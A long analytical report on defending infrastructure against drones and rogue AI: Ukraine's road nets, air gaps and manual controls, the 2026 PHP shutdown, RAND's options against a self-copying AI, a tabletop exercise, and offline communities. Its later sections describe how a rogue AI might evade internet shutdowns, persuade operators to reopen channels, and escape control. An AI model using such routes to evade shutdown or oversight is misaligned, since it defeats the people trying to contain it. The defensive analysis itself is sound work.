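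The two series agree reasonably well. The 534 km from 2025 and the 1,560 km built by early October total about 2,094 km, which leaves only 100 to 200 km for the six weeks to mid-November. Work therefore seems to have slowed in the autumn.

The building rates that officials announce are harder to reconcile with the totals. In February the ministry said that crews had gone from 5 km a day to 12, and would reach 20 in March (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026)). In May the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the rate at 8.5 km a day, up from 4 in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026) later gave 9.2. But crews completed 1,560 km in the first nine months of the year, an average of 5.7 km a day, and they averaged only 6.9 in July, one of the best months. The higher rates probably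 describe good weeks, so the averages are a better basis for planning a similar programme.

Ukraine is far from its target of 4,000 km by the end of 2026. The ministry's announcement described this both as a total and as an "additional" 4,000 km. Even if it meant the total, which is the easier target, crews in mid-November still had about 1,800 km to build in six and a half weeks, or roughly 40 km a day. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 kilometers of front-line roads* (2026) reported a plan for the roads that matter most for supplies and for evacuating the wounded. Those 600 km may overlap with the larger programme, so they should not be added to its total.

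The government added 1.6 billion hryvnias, about $37 million, for nets in February. A regional official in Kherson has quoted a price per kilometre but did not say whether it includes poles, labour or repairs, so it can't be used to compare the cost of nets with that of other defences.

Despite missing the target, the government approved a strategy in October 2026 for defensive lines up to 2028. Its priorities include protecting supply routes from drones, joint planning and digital records of fortifications (Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, *Схвалено Стратегію інженерного обладнання оборонних рубежів на період до 2028 року*). Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*, interprets the strategy as turning an improvised defence into a standard one.

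### Do the nets save lives?

Nets over roads almost certainly stop some drones, but the public evidence does not show how many. *Ukraine Plans 4,000 km Anti-Drone "Net Corridors" to Protect Frontline Logistics Routes* (Kohanets, 2026) cites short videos, including one that shows several Russian drones caught in a net on a supply road to Pokrovsk. Fedorov says protected roads save lives. Neither Kohanets nor the ministry's announcements give figures for hits or losses on a road before and after crews covered it.

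Footage of drones caught in nets shows that nets can stop drones, but not what share they stop. Caught drones stay in the net, where anyone can film them, while drones that get through blow themselves up, and the army has good reasons not to publish pictures of its burnt lorries.

Attacks on civilian traffic continue. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, recorded drone strikes on civilian cars in Kherson on 30 June and 3 July 2026. On 1 July drones hit public transport there, killing two people and injuring more than a dozen. By then crews had covered over 200 km of road in the region with nets. But OSW does not say whether those vehicles were under nets, so the strikes don't show that the nets failed. Many roads may have had none.

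A fair test of the nets would measure hits per thousand journeys on both the covered road and nearby uncovered ones, and the number of drones sent at each. Hits on the covered road alone could mislead, because pilots may switch to another road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parallel roads each suffer ten hits a month. Crews cover one, and hits there fall to five. If pilots turn to the other road and hits there rise to fifteen, the nets have protected the covered road, but the total is still twenty hits a month.

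There is some indirect evidence that nets work. Ukraine knows its own losses and keeps building nets. Russia, which has had every chance to see how its drones fared against them, has hung nets over an oil depot at Velikiye Luki. Neither fact shows how well nets work, and governments sometimes keep paying for defences mainly because people can see them. Still, it would be odd for two armies at war to spend this much effort on something their own soldiers found useless.

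A side that doesn't protect a road may have to stop using it. After Ukrainian drone attacks, Russia reportedly banned regular bus services on two of the main highways through the territory it occupies. A net that stops only some drones may be worth having if it keeps an ambulance route open.

### Where nets fail

A road net protects vehicles only while they are on the road, and they have to leave it at some point. The houses and fields alongside have no cover. Oleksandr Tolokonnikov, deputy head of the Kherson administration, said the whole city could not be covered quickly, so crews chose the most exposed stretches. The other side can also tell from the fixed poles which roads matter.

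Nets need constant repair. The ministry has published figures for both building and repair in three months of 2026:

| Month | New protection | Average per day | Damaged protection restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 125 km | about 5 km | 55 km |
| May | 211 km | 6.8 km | 38 km |
| July | 215 km | 6.9 km | 16.5 km |

In February crews restored 44 km of netting for every 100 km they built, and in July fewer than 8 km, even though there was far more netting to damage by then. The nets may have been sturdier or the weather better (the ministry mentioned bad conditions in February), or crews may have left damaged stretches alone. The ministry does not say which. The running totals count what crews have built, so the length of intact netting on any given day is smaller by an unknown amount. Repairs are also dangerous because they can draw crews into the open, and Fedorov lists repair teams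 among the targets of Russian drones.

Nets can stop only small drones, however well they are maintained. The energy a net must absorb is ½ × m × v², where m is the drone's mass and v its speed. A 3 kg FPV drone flying at 25 metres per second carries about 940 joules. A Shahed of about 200 kg at 50 metres per second carries 250,000, more than 250 times as much, and tears through anything hung on roadside poles. Even if a net set off its warhead, four metres of air would not protect against tens of kilograms of explosive.

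The nets also catch birds, which either can't see the mesh or don't recognise it as an obstacle. Greenbaum reports that trapped birds break bones or strangle themselves as they struggle, and that many starve because nobody finds them. Anyone who tries to cut one free has to watch for drones. Few people would take the nets down for this reason on a road under daily attack, but the harm to birds is a stronger objection at a power station that may never be attacked.

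Armies also put nets and cages on the vehicles themselves. The British company QinetiQ first supplied such nets in Afghanistan in 2010 to protect against rocket-propelled grenades, according to Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Vendors’ push to drone-proof vehicles with nets goes beyond Ukraine*. She reports that such systems have proved effective in Ukraine. But Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis told her that the mesh is a last resort and will not make a vehicle drone-proof. A skilled pilot can aim for the gaps where parts of the netting join, humidity and sand wear the material out, and every hit weakens it.

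The weakening matters a great deal when several drones attack. As an invented example, suppose a new vehicle net has an 80% chance of stopping a drone. If the net stayed undamaged, it would stop three in a row 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If its chance fell to 60% for the second drone and 40% for the third, it would stop all three only 19% of the time. A drone costs far less than an armoured vehicle, so an attacker can easily afford to send three.

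After cages and metal spines, Russian vehicles now carry nylon nets. Axe (2026), in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*, puts the benefit at possibly "a few minutes". At 60 km/h, three extra minutes are enough for a vehicle to dash 3 km between two places with cover, but not to cross all 15 km of the zone where drones hunt.

### Nets outside a war zone

Nine years after Weaver asked for cheap defences that civilians could use, Sweden began testing one such defence, protective nets against drones. The civil defence agency, MCF, and the research institute RISE tried them out on 12 and 13 November 2026 at a drone test site in Västervik. Public authorities, rescue services and companies took part, according to *Sweden Tests Drone Nets* (Teige, 2026).

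According to Cedar News' *Här testas nät som skydd mot attackdrönare i Västervik* (2026), the trials were meant to explore how to protect essential services when nobody can shoot down or jam the drones. A waterworks in peacetime is usually in this position, because its staff have no guns and a jammer strong enough to stop a drone may also cut off the neighbours' phones. A net doesn't need soldiers to operate it, unlike the rest of Ukraine's defence.

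A waterworks is in some ways easier to protect than a road because it is small and its staff can inspect the net every morning. But it is also a more attractive target for a single large drone, which no ordinary net will stop. Ukraine's reports don't record how many drones of a given weight and speed a given net stopped, or how many hits the net took before it needed replacing. Those figures would be the most useful thing the Swedish researchers could publish.

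### When nobody is flying the drone

Most of the drones that hit Ukraine's nets still have human pilots. Reuters (2026) reports that the drones striking supply routes, hospitals and civilian traffic are remotely piloted. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence about how nets work against propellers, but only indirect evidence about how they would work against the film's autonomous swarms.

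A net made for FPV drones can have fairly wide holes, and a drone the size of a small toy may fly through them. Finer mesh would stop such a drone, but is heavier and catches more wind and snow.

The bigger difference is probably the number of drones. Each FPV drone today needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, which limits how many can attack at once. If the drones steer themselves, the limit is how many the attacker can build. Each hit wears down the nets, so nets that protect a road from ten drones a day may fail against a hundred, even if each drone is no more capable.

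Against today's drones, Ukraine uses interceptors and ground robots as well as nets. Its interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). In the first week of July, the air force reported destroying or neutralising 1,303 of 1,592 long-range drones, decoys and missiles (82%), leaving 289. Ground robots, used in place of crewed vehicles, made more than 66,000 supply and evacuation trips in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026), and some of them travelled under the nets.

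Jammers and nets work well together because they fail for different reasons. A drone controlled through a glass cable can't be jammed, but a net can still stop it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that jamming stops 60 of every 100 drones and nets stop 70% of the rest, so 12 get through. If the attacker switches to drones that guide themselves, the jammers stop none and 30 get through. The nets would have to stop 88 of every 100 to bring that back down to 12.

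## Disconnecting the systems people depend on

A net over a road cannot stop an AI system from shutting down a town's water pumps through their control computer. To prevent that, operators can disconnect a single site, such as a waterworks or a hospital. A few researchers have also asked whether a government could disconnect the whole internet. There is much better evidence for disconnecting single sites than for disconnecting the internet.

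### What an air gap stops

Many sites protect their control computers with a firewall, which inspects incoming messages and rejects suspicious ones. A skilled attacker can disguise a message or find a flaw in the firewall itself. An air gap removes the network connection, so even a much more skilled attacker can't send a message in while the computers stay disconnected.

An air gap is hard to maintain because the plant behind it still depends on exchanges with the outside. Its software needs updates, its managers want production figures, and contractors bring laptops to repair equipment. Any of these exchanges can let a harmful program in.

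Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. People carried it in, probably without knowing. Stuxnet then changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges.

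Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but the gap still limited the attackers, so the attack does not prove that air gaps are useless. Because they could not steer the program from outside, the attackers had to learn the plant's layout in advance and build in nearly every decision. An AI system might not face that limit. Small AI models already run on ordinary laptops, so a program that crossed a gap could in principle examine the plant and make its own decisions there.

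The risk depends heavily on how often people carry devices in. As an invented example, if one device in 1,000 is harmful and staff and contractors bring in 20 a week, the chance that at least one harmful device gets in over a year is 1 − 0.999^1,040, or about 65%. At one device a week, it is about 5%. Some plants reduce the number with a one-way link, hardware that can send readings out but cannot receive data, so nobody has to carry production figures out by hand.

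### Controls without software

An air gap keeps commands out, but it doesn't help once the control computer has failed or is showing false readings. A plant then needs manual controls, which a person moves, or analogue controls, which work by physics alone. The float valve in a toilet cistern is an analogue control that closes when the water reaches a certain height, and it has no program to rewrite. With a simple speed gauge wired straight to a centrifuge, the operators at Natanz could have seen that their screens were wrong.

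Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Center for a New American Security, 2014) that digital systems are insecure because of the same features that make them useful, such as their complexity and their ability to communicate. He wanted countries to deliberately give up some of those benefits in the few systems they cannot do without. Engineers would remove functions to reduce the number of weak points, and would add people and non-digital devices that an attacker could not defeat by hacking. This guards against common-cause failure, because a hand-turned valve and a computer rarely fail for the same reason. Danzig did not propose stripping down every system, because stripped-down systems cost more to run.

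US senators proposed something similar for the power grid after hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015. According to Daily Energy Insider's *Senate approves bill seeking low tech solutions to thwart grid hackers*, the bill's sponsors argued that with "retro" equipment even the best hackers would have to touch the grid physically. About 225,000 people lost power in the Ukraine attack, as Daily Energy Insider reported in an earlier article. Crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The manual equipment shortened the blackout but didn't prevent it, so the sponsors overstated its role when they credited it with keeping Ukraine's grid running.

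The bill, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, set up a two-year pilot programme for the national laboratories to look for new kinds of weakness and test remedies, including "analog and nondigital control systems", and required the Department of Energy to report the findings to Congress (Utility Dive). The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), recommended that the bill pass. Congress then added it to the annual defence bill, which the House approved by 377 votes to 48, according to SecurityWeek, and President Trump signed in December 2019.

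An earlier Senate version of the act provided $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, ExecutiveGov reported, which together is less than a third of what Ukraine added for road nets in February 2026. In 2022 the Department of Energy published a national strategy that grew out of the act. Under the strategy, engineers would design equipment so that a hacked computer could not cause the worst kinds of damage.

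Kauffman, in *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, describes plans by the US electricity industry to run the grid without its digital layer. The plans depend on keeping old hardware such as pistol-grip handles, the switches operators use to open and close circuits by hand. A company that removes the handles to save space loses the ability to carry out such plans.

The grid is becoming more digital. Idaho National Laboratory's *Center for Securing Digital Energy Technology* lists smart meters, AI-powered control systems and cloud platforms among the technologies whose spread could create security risks. Andy Bochman, a grid strategist there, called AI "too helpful to ignore" in an article by the laboratory, but warned that it may become unreliable when it gets bad data or nobody checks its results.

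### What people can run by hand

Whether a function can go back to manual operation depends on how fast it has to happen and how much information it needs.

| Function | Without networked computers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Hand-turned valves, raised tanks, float valves | Power for the pumps, and staff who can test and treat water |
| Switching power lines | Handles at each substation | A crew at each site, and a way to talk to them |
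| Cutting off a short circuit | Relays made of magnets and springs | Spare parts, and technicians who know the old devices |
| Hospital records | Paper charts | Slower care, and no access to past records |
| Shop payments | Cash | Banks must restock it |
| Food deliveries to a city | Phone calls and standing orders | Too many orders for people to track |

Analogue equipment does not always need a person to operate it. In a short circuit, equipment has to cut the power within a fraction of a second, far faster than a person can react, but a relay with no software can do that.

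Controlling something by hand is also different from powering it by hand. Take a town of 10,000 people who each need 15 litres of water a day in an emergency, from a source 30 metres below the tank. Lifting the water takes

150,000 kg × 9.8 × 30 m ≈ 44 million joules

A person can work at about 75 watts for eight hours, which is 2.2 million joules, and a hand pump might waste half of that. So about 40 people pumping all day could supply enough water to keep the town alive. Supplying normal use, perhaps 150 litres per person, would take 400 people. Human labour can't generate a town's electricity, so a grid operated by hand still needs its generators and fuel.

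Staffing is the other constraint. Keeping one person at a substation day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A company with 300 substations would need 1,260 people, and few companies have that many trained staff available. A realistic plan would staff only the substations that feed hospitals and waterworks.

### The PHP shutdown of October 2026

In October 2026 hundreds of websites went offline because of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, although attackers had mostly not exploited them. Researchers using AI tools had found that the flaws, both more than a decade old, could let an attacker take over a server. They reported this on 11 August to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation quietly gave a fix to the largest web hosts and planned to publish it on 21 October, but details leaked a day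 early (Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Calif, one of the companies that found the flaws, had published a video of the attack by mistake (Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

For about a day, then, attackers had clues while most site owners had no fix. Security agencies in several countries advised owners who could not repair their sites quickly to take them down. According to *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (BBC News, in Graphic Online, 2026), Finland's government closed its public web services, the BBC took some programme pages offline (it had not confirmed that PHP was the reason), and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down several systems until it could repair them. McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites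 offline after flaw warnings* (2026) reports that Britain ordered dozens of official sites offline.

The shutdowns mostly affected people who wanted ordinary services. Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026) reports that Denmark's school platform closed and that French regional authorities published their notices on social media and on posters. In Belgium some federal police websites went down, but this did little harm because the most important service, the emergency number 101, did not depend on them and kept working. Wikipedia's disruption was short. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) records 3,195 complaints at one point in the day, and the foundation marked its repairs complete about nine hours later.

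Closing a site protects it from attacks through its web pages, but this benefit is harder to measure because it depends on how likely an attack is. If an open, unrepaired site had a 1% chance of being taken over each hour, its risk over a day was 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%, and a site with private records should have closed. If the chance was 0.01% an hour, a day offline avoided a risk of only 0.24%, and many owners would have done better to stay online. On 21 October nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth.

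The mass hacking that many experts expected did not happen. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026), who had also expected a wave of hacks, attributes this mainly to the secret repairs at the big web hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Amazon detected some attacks before the fix was public. So the shutdowns may have prevented some break-ins, but they were probably not the main reason mass hacking was avoided. In Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026), the BBC's technology editor compares the flaws to an unexploded bomb and calls the response the most dramatic she has seen to an attack that had not yet occurred. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

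The sites were able to close because a repair was a day away. Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get one, partly because they run versions that the foundation no longer maintains. Those systems would have to stay offline permanently to avoid the danger.

### Disconnecting the world

Closing one site would not stop an AI system that has copied itself across the world, because its other copies would keep running. The most careful study of what a government could do in that case is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Vermeer examines three global measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He assumes an extreme case, in which the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat and can keep running without people to maintain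 it.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a burst of electromagnetic energy, which creates damaging voltages in wires below. The strongest fields reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy the small electronics connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and many devices have some protection against voltage spikes. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the effect without setting off a real pulse.

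It would also take many warheads. Each explosion produces a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 explosions, which is within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

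A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could harm people more than it harms the AI. Long wires pick up the most energy, so power lines are vulnerable, while data centres may be fairly well shielded. A pulse might still stop the AI's computers by cutting their electricity, but hospitals would lose power too. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and he would rather cut the power to the AI's computers where their locations are known.

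An **internet shutdown** would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that a government might attack.

| Part of the internet | How much there is to shut | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements of the routes data can take | Nearly all of the giant networks at the centre, many of them abroad | Routes through smaller and private networks |
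| The directory that turns names into numeric addresses | 12 operators of its central servers, nine with US headquarters | Using stored copies or the numbers themselves |
| Exchange buildings and undersea cables | Over 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables | Private cables, satellites, links within countries |

People need the directory, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", far more than an AI does. It looks easiest to shut because it has so few operators. Copies stored around the internet would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, most people could not find a website, but an AI system that had kept a list of numeric addresses could carry on.

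Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but he thinks a complete physical shutdown is infeasible. He considers the other two methods possible, at least for a time, if the AI cannot find another way to communicate, though a very capable one probably could. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from every infected computer without using the internet to organise the work. Meanwhile, they would be without much of their banking, traffic control, emergency services and industrial control.

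**Specialised counter-AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that would fight a rogue AI on the networks. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. These programs would do less damage to people's equipment than a pulse or a shutdown, unless they got out of control.

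That risk is hard to remove. Tight restrictions may cause the hunter to lose to an opponent that has none, but loosening them may turn it into another rogue AI. Its owners could give the hunter whole data centres, an advantage over the rogue, which would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer rates counter-AI as relatively more likely to work than the other measures but highly speculative. A year later, the break-in skills it needs are less speculative. The security company Wiz reported that AI models helped it to develop and adapt working attacks on PHP sites within hours. Nobody has shown that a hunter would stay under control while fighting another AI.

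Vermeer suggests combining the measures, starting with counter-AI hunter programs, then shutting down the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the hunter programs need networks to travel on, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run in.

He judges that none of these tools is likely to be reliable when one country uses them suddenly, so governments should put prevention first and agree on plans with other countries before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as splitting up networks or cutting the power to particular data centres, but thinks they are probably essential.

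### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, each with a different group of 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers and knowledge. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had to advise the President on how to respond.

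They first heard that a massive cyberattack was under way and that the government could not tell who was behind it. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through the world's computers for no known reason and controlled some robots and drones, as well as water and power systems.

The players wanted to do very different things depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. They identified three things the country lacked:

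- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- secure communications and backup systems for essential services
- a detailed plan, written in advance, for finding compromised systems, including robots, and shutting them down

Many of them thought that an effective response might be almost impossible once the AI had spread that far.

The exercise is weak evidence about what a rogue AI would do, because RAND wrote the AI's actions. It is better evidence about what experienced people would want and not have. Unlike the players' other responses, backups such as hand valves at a waterworks can be used before anyone knows who the attacker is. A government that retaliates before then may hit the wrong country and start a war.

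### Whether backups make disconnection affordable

The main objection to disconnection is that hospitals and supplies of food and water now depend on the same networks an AI would use, so shutting those networks down could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports, health services and news networks without any attack, according to The Sociable. Deliberately shutting down the whole internet would be far worse.

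But preparation can reduce this harm. Vermeer expects massive harm from a shutdown "without preparation". A hospital with paper forms, stored fuel and staff who have practised can work offline for a while, with some harm to its patients, but without them it may have to turn ambulances away within the hour.

A simple rule shows why the difference matters. Disconnecting is worth it when the chance of an attack is greater than the cost of disconnecting divided by the harm the attack would do:

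p > C / L

Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of harm to a hospital, and a day offline would do 10 units without backups or 2 with them. A hospital without backups should then disconnect only if the chance of an attack that day is above 10%, while one with backups should disconnect if it is above 2%. Early warnings are usually vague, as the PHP leak was, so a hospital that can act on a 2% chance will often be offline before the attack arrives, while one that has to wait for 10% may disconnect too late.

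The reply is weaker for long shutdowns. A hospital's fuel may last four days, and if the harm then jumps from 2 units a day to 20, the hospital is worse off than the original objection assumed. Removing an AI from computers all over the world would take much longer than four days. Backups that last for months are more like those of communities that live without networks, and a modern city can't adopt them quickly.

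Backups can also depend on the systems they are meant to replace. Many phone lines now run over the internet, and a generator can't be refuelled if the fuel supplier takes orders only online. The longer a shutdown lasts, the more pressure there is to end it. An AI system with a single channel left open could use it to persuade an operator that the danger has passed.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that people could design safeguards to protect infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Nobody can test that claim. But the post also points out that such defences would work against people who misuse AI, including hostile states, which is a good reason to build them even if they might not stop a superintelligence.

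The case for backups is strong for a single site over a few days, but weak for a global shutdown with no end date. An operator can test whether a site can cope offline by unplugging its network cable for a weekend and running it with its usual weekend staff.

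## Keeping AI out by rule and custom

Operators can disconnect a waterworks so that an AI system cannot send it commands. A social barrier leaves the connection in place, but people agree not to use it. For example, a court can forbid its judges to consult a chatbot, a magazine can promise to print only human writing, and a family can ban phones from the dinner table. A place or activity that people protect in this way is an AI-free zone.

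An AI system beyond human control won't obey a court's rules, but if people obey them, the system has fewer devices to work through and fewer people to talk to. A group's protection therefore depends on how well its members keep the rules.

### What the campaigns are for

People were already calling for AI-free spaces in 2023. The proposals that have got furthest in law are for something more modest, a right to live offline.

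In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity", according to IamExpat's *The right to be offline*. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024. The idea came from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, who wanted to base digital rights on people's status as people rather than as owners of data. Both cantons included a "right to an offline life", so their public services can never become completely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*.

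That right does not keep AI out of the services themselves. A clerk in Geneva who receives a paper form can still feed it to an AI system. The Pirate Party's proposal in Zurich would have gone further, giving people a right "not to be judged by a machine" and protection from digital tracking and analysis. The cantonal authorities objected that running every service both online and offline would be expensive. In November 2025 voters rejected both the proposal and the cantonal parliament's milder alternative (Kanton Zürich, 2025).

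Germany has a similar campaign. The digital rights group Digitalcourage launched a petition in 2024 because the post and the railways were increasingly forcing customers to use their apps, according to EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right*. The group wants the constitution to forbid disadvantaging anyone for not using digital means of access. It delivered the signatures to members of parliament in May 2026, according to its *70.111 Unterschriften gegen Digitalzwang überreicht*.

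Joachim Ebmeyer, a Christian Democrat who accepted the petition, said his party was open to the idea. But he wants digital services to be the norm, with alternatives where people would otherwise be shut out. This is much narrower than the petition's proposal, since it covers a pensioner who has no smartphone but perhaps not someone who owns one and refuses to use it. A group that rejects AI on principle would need the petition's version.

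Some of the 2026 campaigns start from a fear of dangerous AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who has paused her degree because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence until effective regulation exists. The same article covers objections about lost jobs, artists' work taken without permission, and data centres' electricity use. Front Porch Republic's *In Defense of Our Country* also mentions extinction, but its case against AI is mostly about human dignity, work and the land that data centres take.

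The two kinds of motive can be hard to separate. In *Jak se přestat trápit budoucností s AI*, Briones (2026) responds to a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He concludes that being offline is the only refuge left. His main example, though, is the car. He owns one and is happy to drive it, and he objects to a technology only when nobody can live a normal life without it. Going offline may well protect someone's attention and independence, but it would do little against the catastrophe in the warning, which would also reach people without phones.

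| Proposal | What it would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an offline life (Geneva, Neuchâtel) | Keep public services available without the internet | Choice and inclusion |
| Right not to be judged by a machine (Zurich, rejected) | Keep AI out of decisions about people | Dignity |
| Ban on digital disadvantage (Germany, petition) | Keep offline access to essential services | Equal treatment |
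| Offline living (Briones) | Keep phones and AI out of daily life | Attention and independence |
| Resistance to data centres (Front Porch Republic) | Stop or slow the spread of AI | Dignity, work and land |
| Pause AI | Halt development of more capable AI | Safety from dangerous AI |

Only Pause AI is mainly about dangerous AI, and it isn't asking for an AI-free place.

The offline rights may still improve safety as a side effect. A town that disconnects its computers needs paper forms and staffed counters as backups, and a law that keeps them in daily use keeps the staff in practice. Cash is another backup, and in March 2026 more than 73% of Swiss voters supported writing its availability into the constitution, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026).

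### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, a group of Christian churches in North America whose members travel by horse and buggy, have refused technologies collectively for more than a century. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt counted more than 300,000 Amish in nearly 2,200 church districts in 2015. Each district makes its own decisions, so practices vary.

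A district has about 16 to 20 households, usually led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the Ordnung, the church's mostly unwritten rules. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he controls the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one that is gradually spreading.

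Districts decide much of this between reviews. Someone tries a new device, the neighbours discuss it, and people look at what nearby districts allow. After some months or years the district may accept the device or tell its owner to give it up. Members care less about how much time a device saves than about whether it makes people independent of one another. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, because hiring keeps him dependent on other people. The rules are strictest in schools, looser in homes, and loosest on distant building sites.

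Phones illustrate this process. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed them in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused a series of conflicts. Families later built shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. In the 1990s builders began carrying mobile phones to sites that had no landline, and many districts might have come to accept them, but the phones then gained internet access, which the Amish already rejected. Some districts have since replaced mobile phones with a wireless box connected to an ordinary handset. It makes calls but cannot send texts or show video, and it is too big to hide easily.

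The Amish keep to these decisions for several reasons. They believe that people choose badly when they choose alone. Districts are also small, and members worship in one another's homes, so a television would be hard to conceal. Refusal also has a benefit, according to a review on the website Peaceful Societies, because the Amish like technologies that set them apart from their neighbours. Finally, members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and Elizabethtown College notes that those who break the promise face church discipline and perhaps excommunication.

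The arrangement also depends on outsiders. Amish businesses sell to them, and a district can get some of the benefits of a technology it has refused through people who use it. Amish travellers ride in outsiders' cars, and members of one very strict group in New York State, who won't speak into a phone, ask non-Amish neighbours to make their calls.

This method does not single out AI for refusal. Some groups in the Ohio county with the most Amish residents are now "all-in on ChatGPT", according to ponder's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*. The method also relies on first seeing what a technology does to other people, which works when the harm is gradual and visible, as it was with gossip on the phone lines. It would give no warning of an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer correct it.

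### One conversation with a persuasive AI

Any rule can fail if someone persuades people to break it, and AI is now better at persuasion than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

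The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved it 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

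Much of AI's advantage came from volume. AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

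Five to ten months later, AI's shift had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers surveyed again.

In a group that seldom meets AI, a member who has one conversation with it and then spends months among neighbours will probably drift most of the way back to their earlier beliefs, because the effect of persuasion fades. But the persuasion only has to last long enough for the member to act, and opening a gate takes a minute. A group can remove the AI's advantage of speed by accepting only letters and waiting a day before acting on them, though the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

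Limiting who has such conversations also helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation would persuade one member in 100 to let an AI in. If all 30 adults in a settlement each have one such conversation, the chance that at least one of them gives way is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If only three members deal with outsiders, the chance is 3%. Requiring two people to open the gate lowers the risk further, unless the same argument works on both.

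These figures probably don't transfer directly to a close-knit group. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and nobody asked them to betray their neighbours. AI can't hold such a conversation with a group that never meets it. A relative or a supplier could still pass on its arguments, but only at human speed.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

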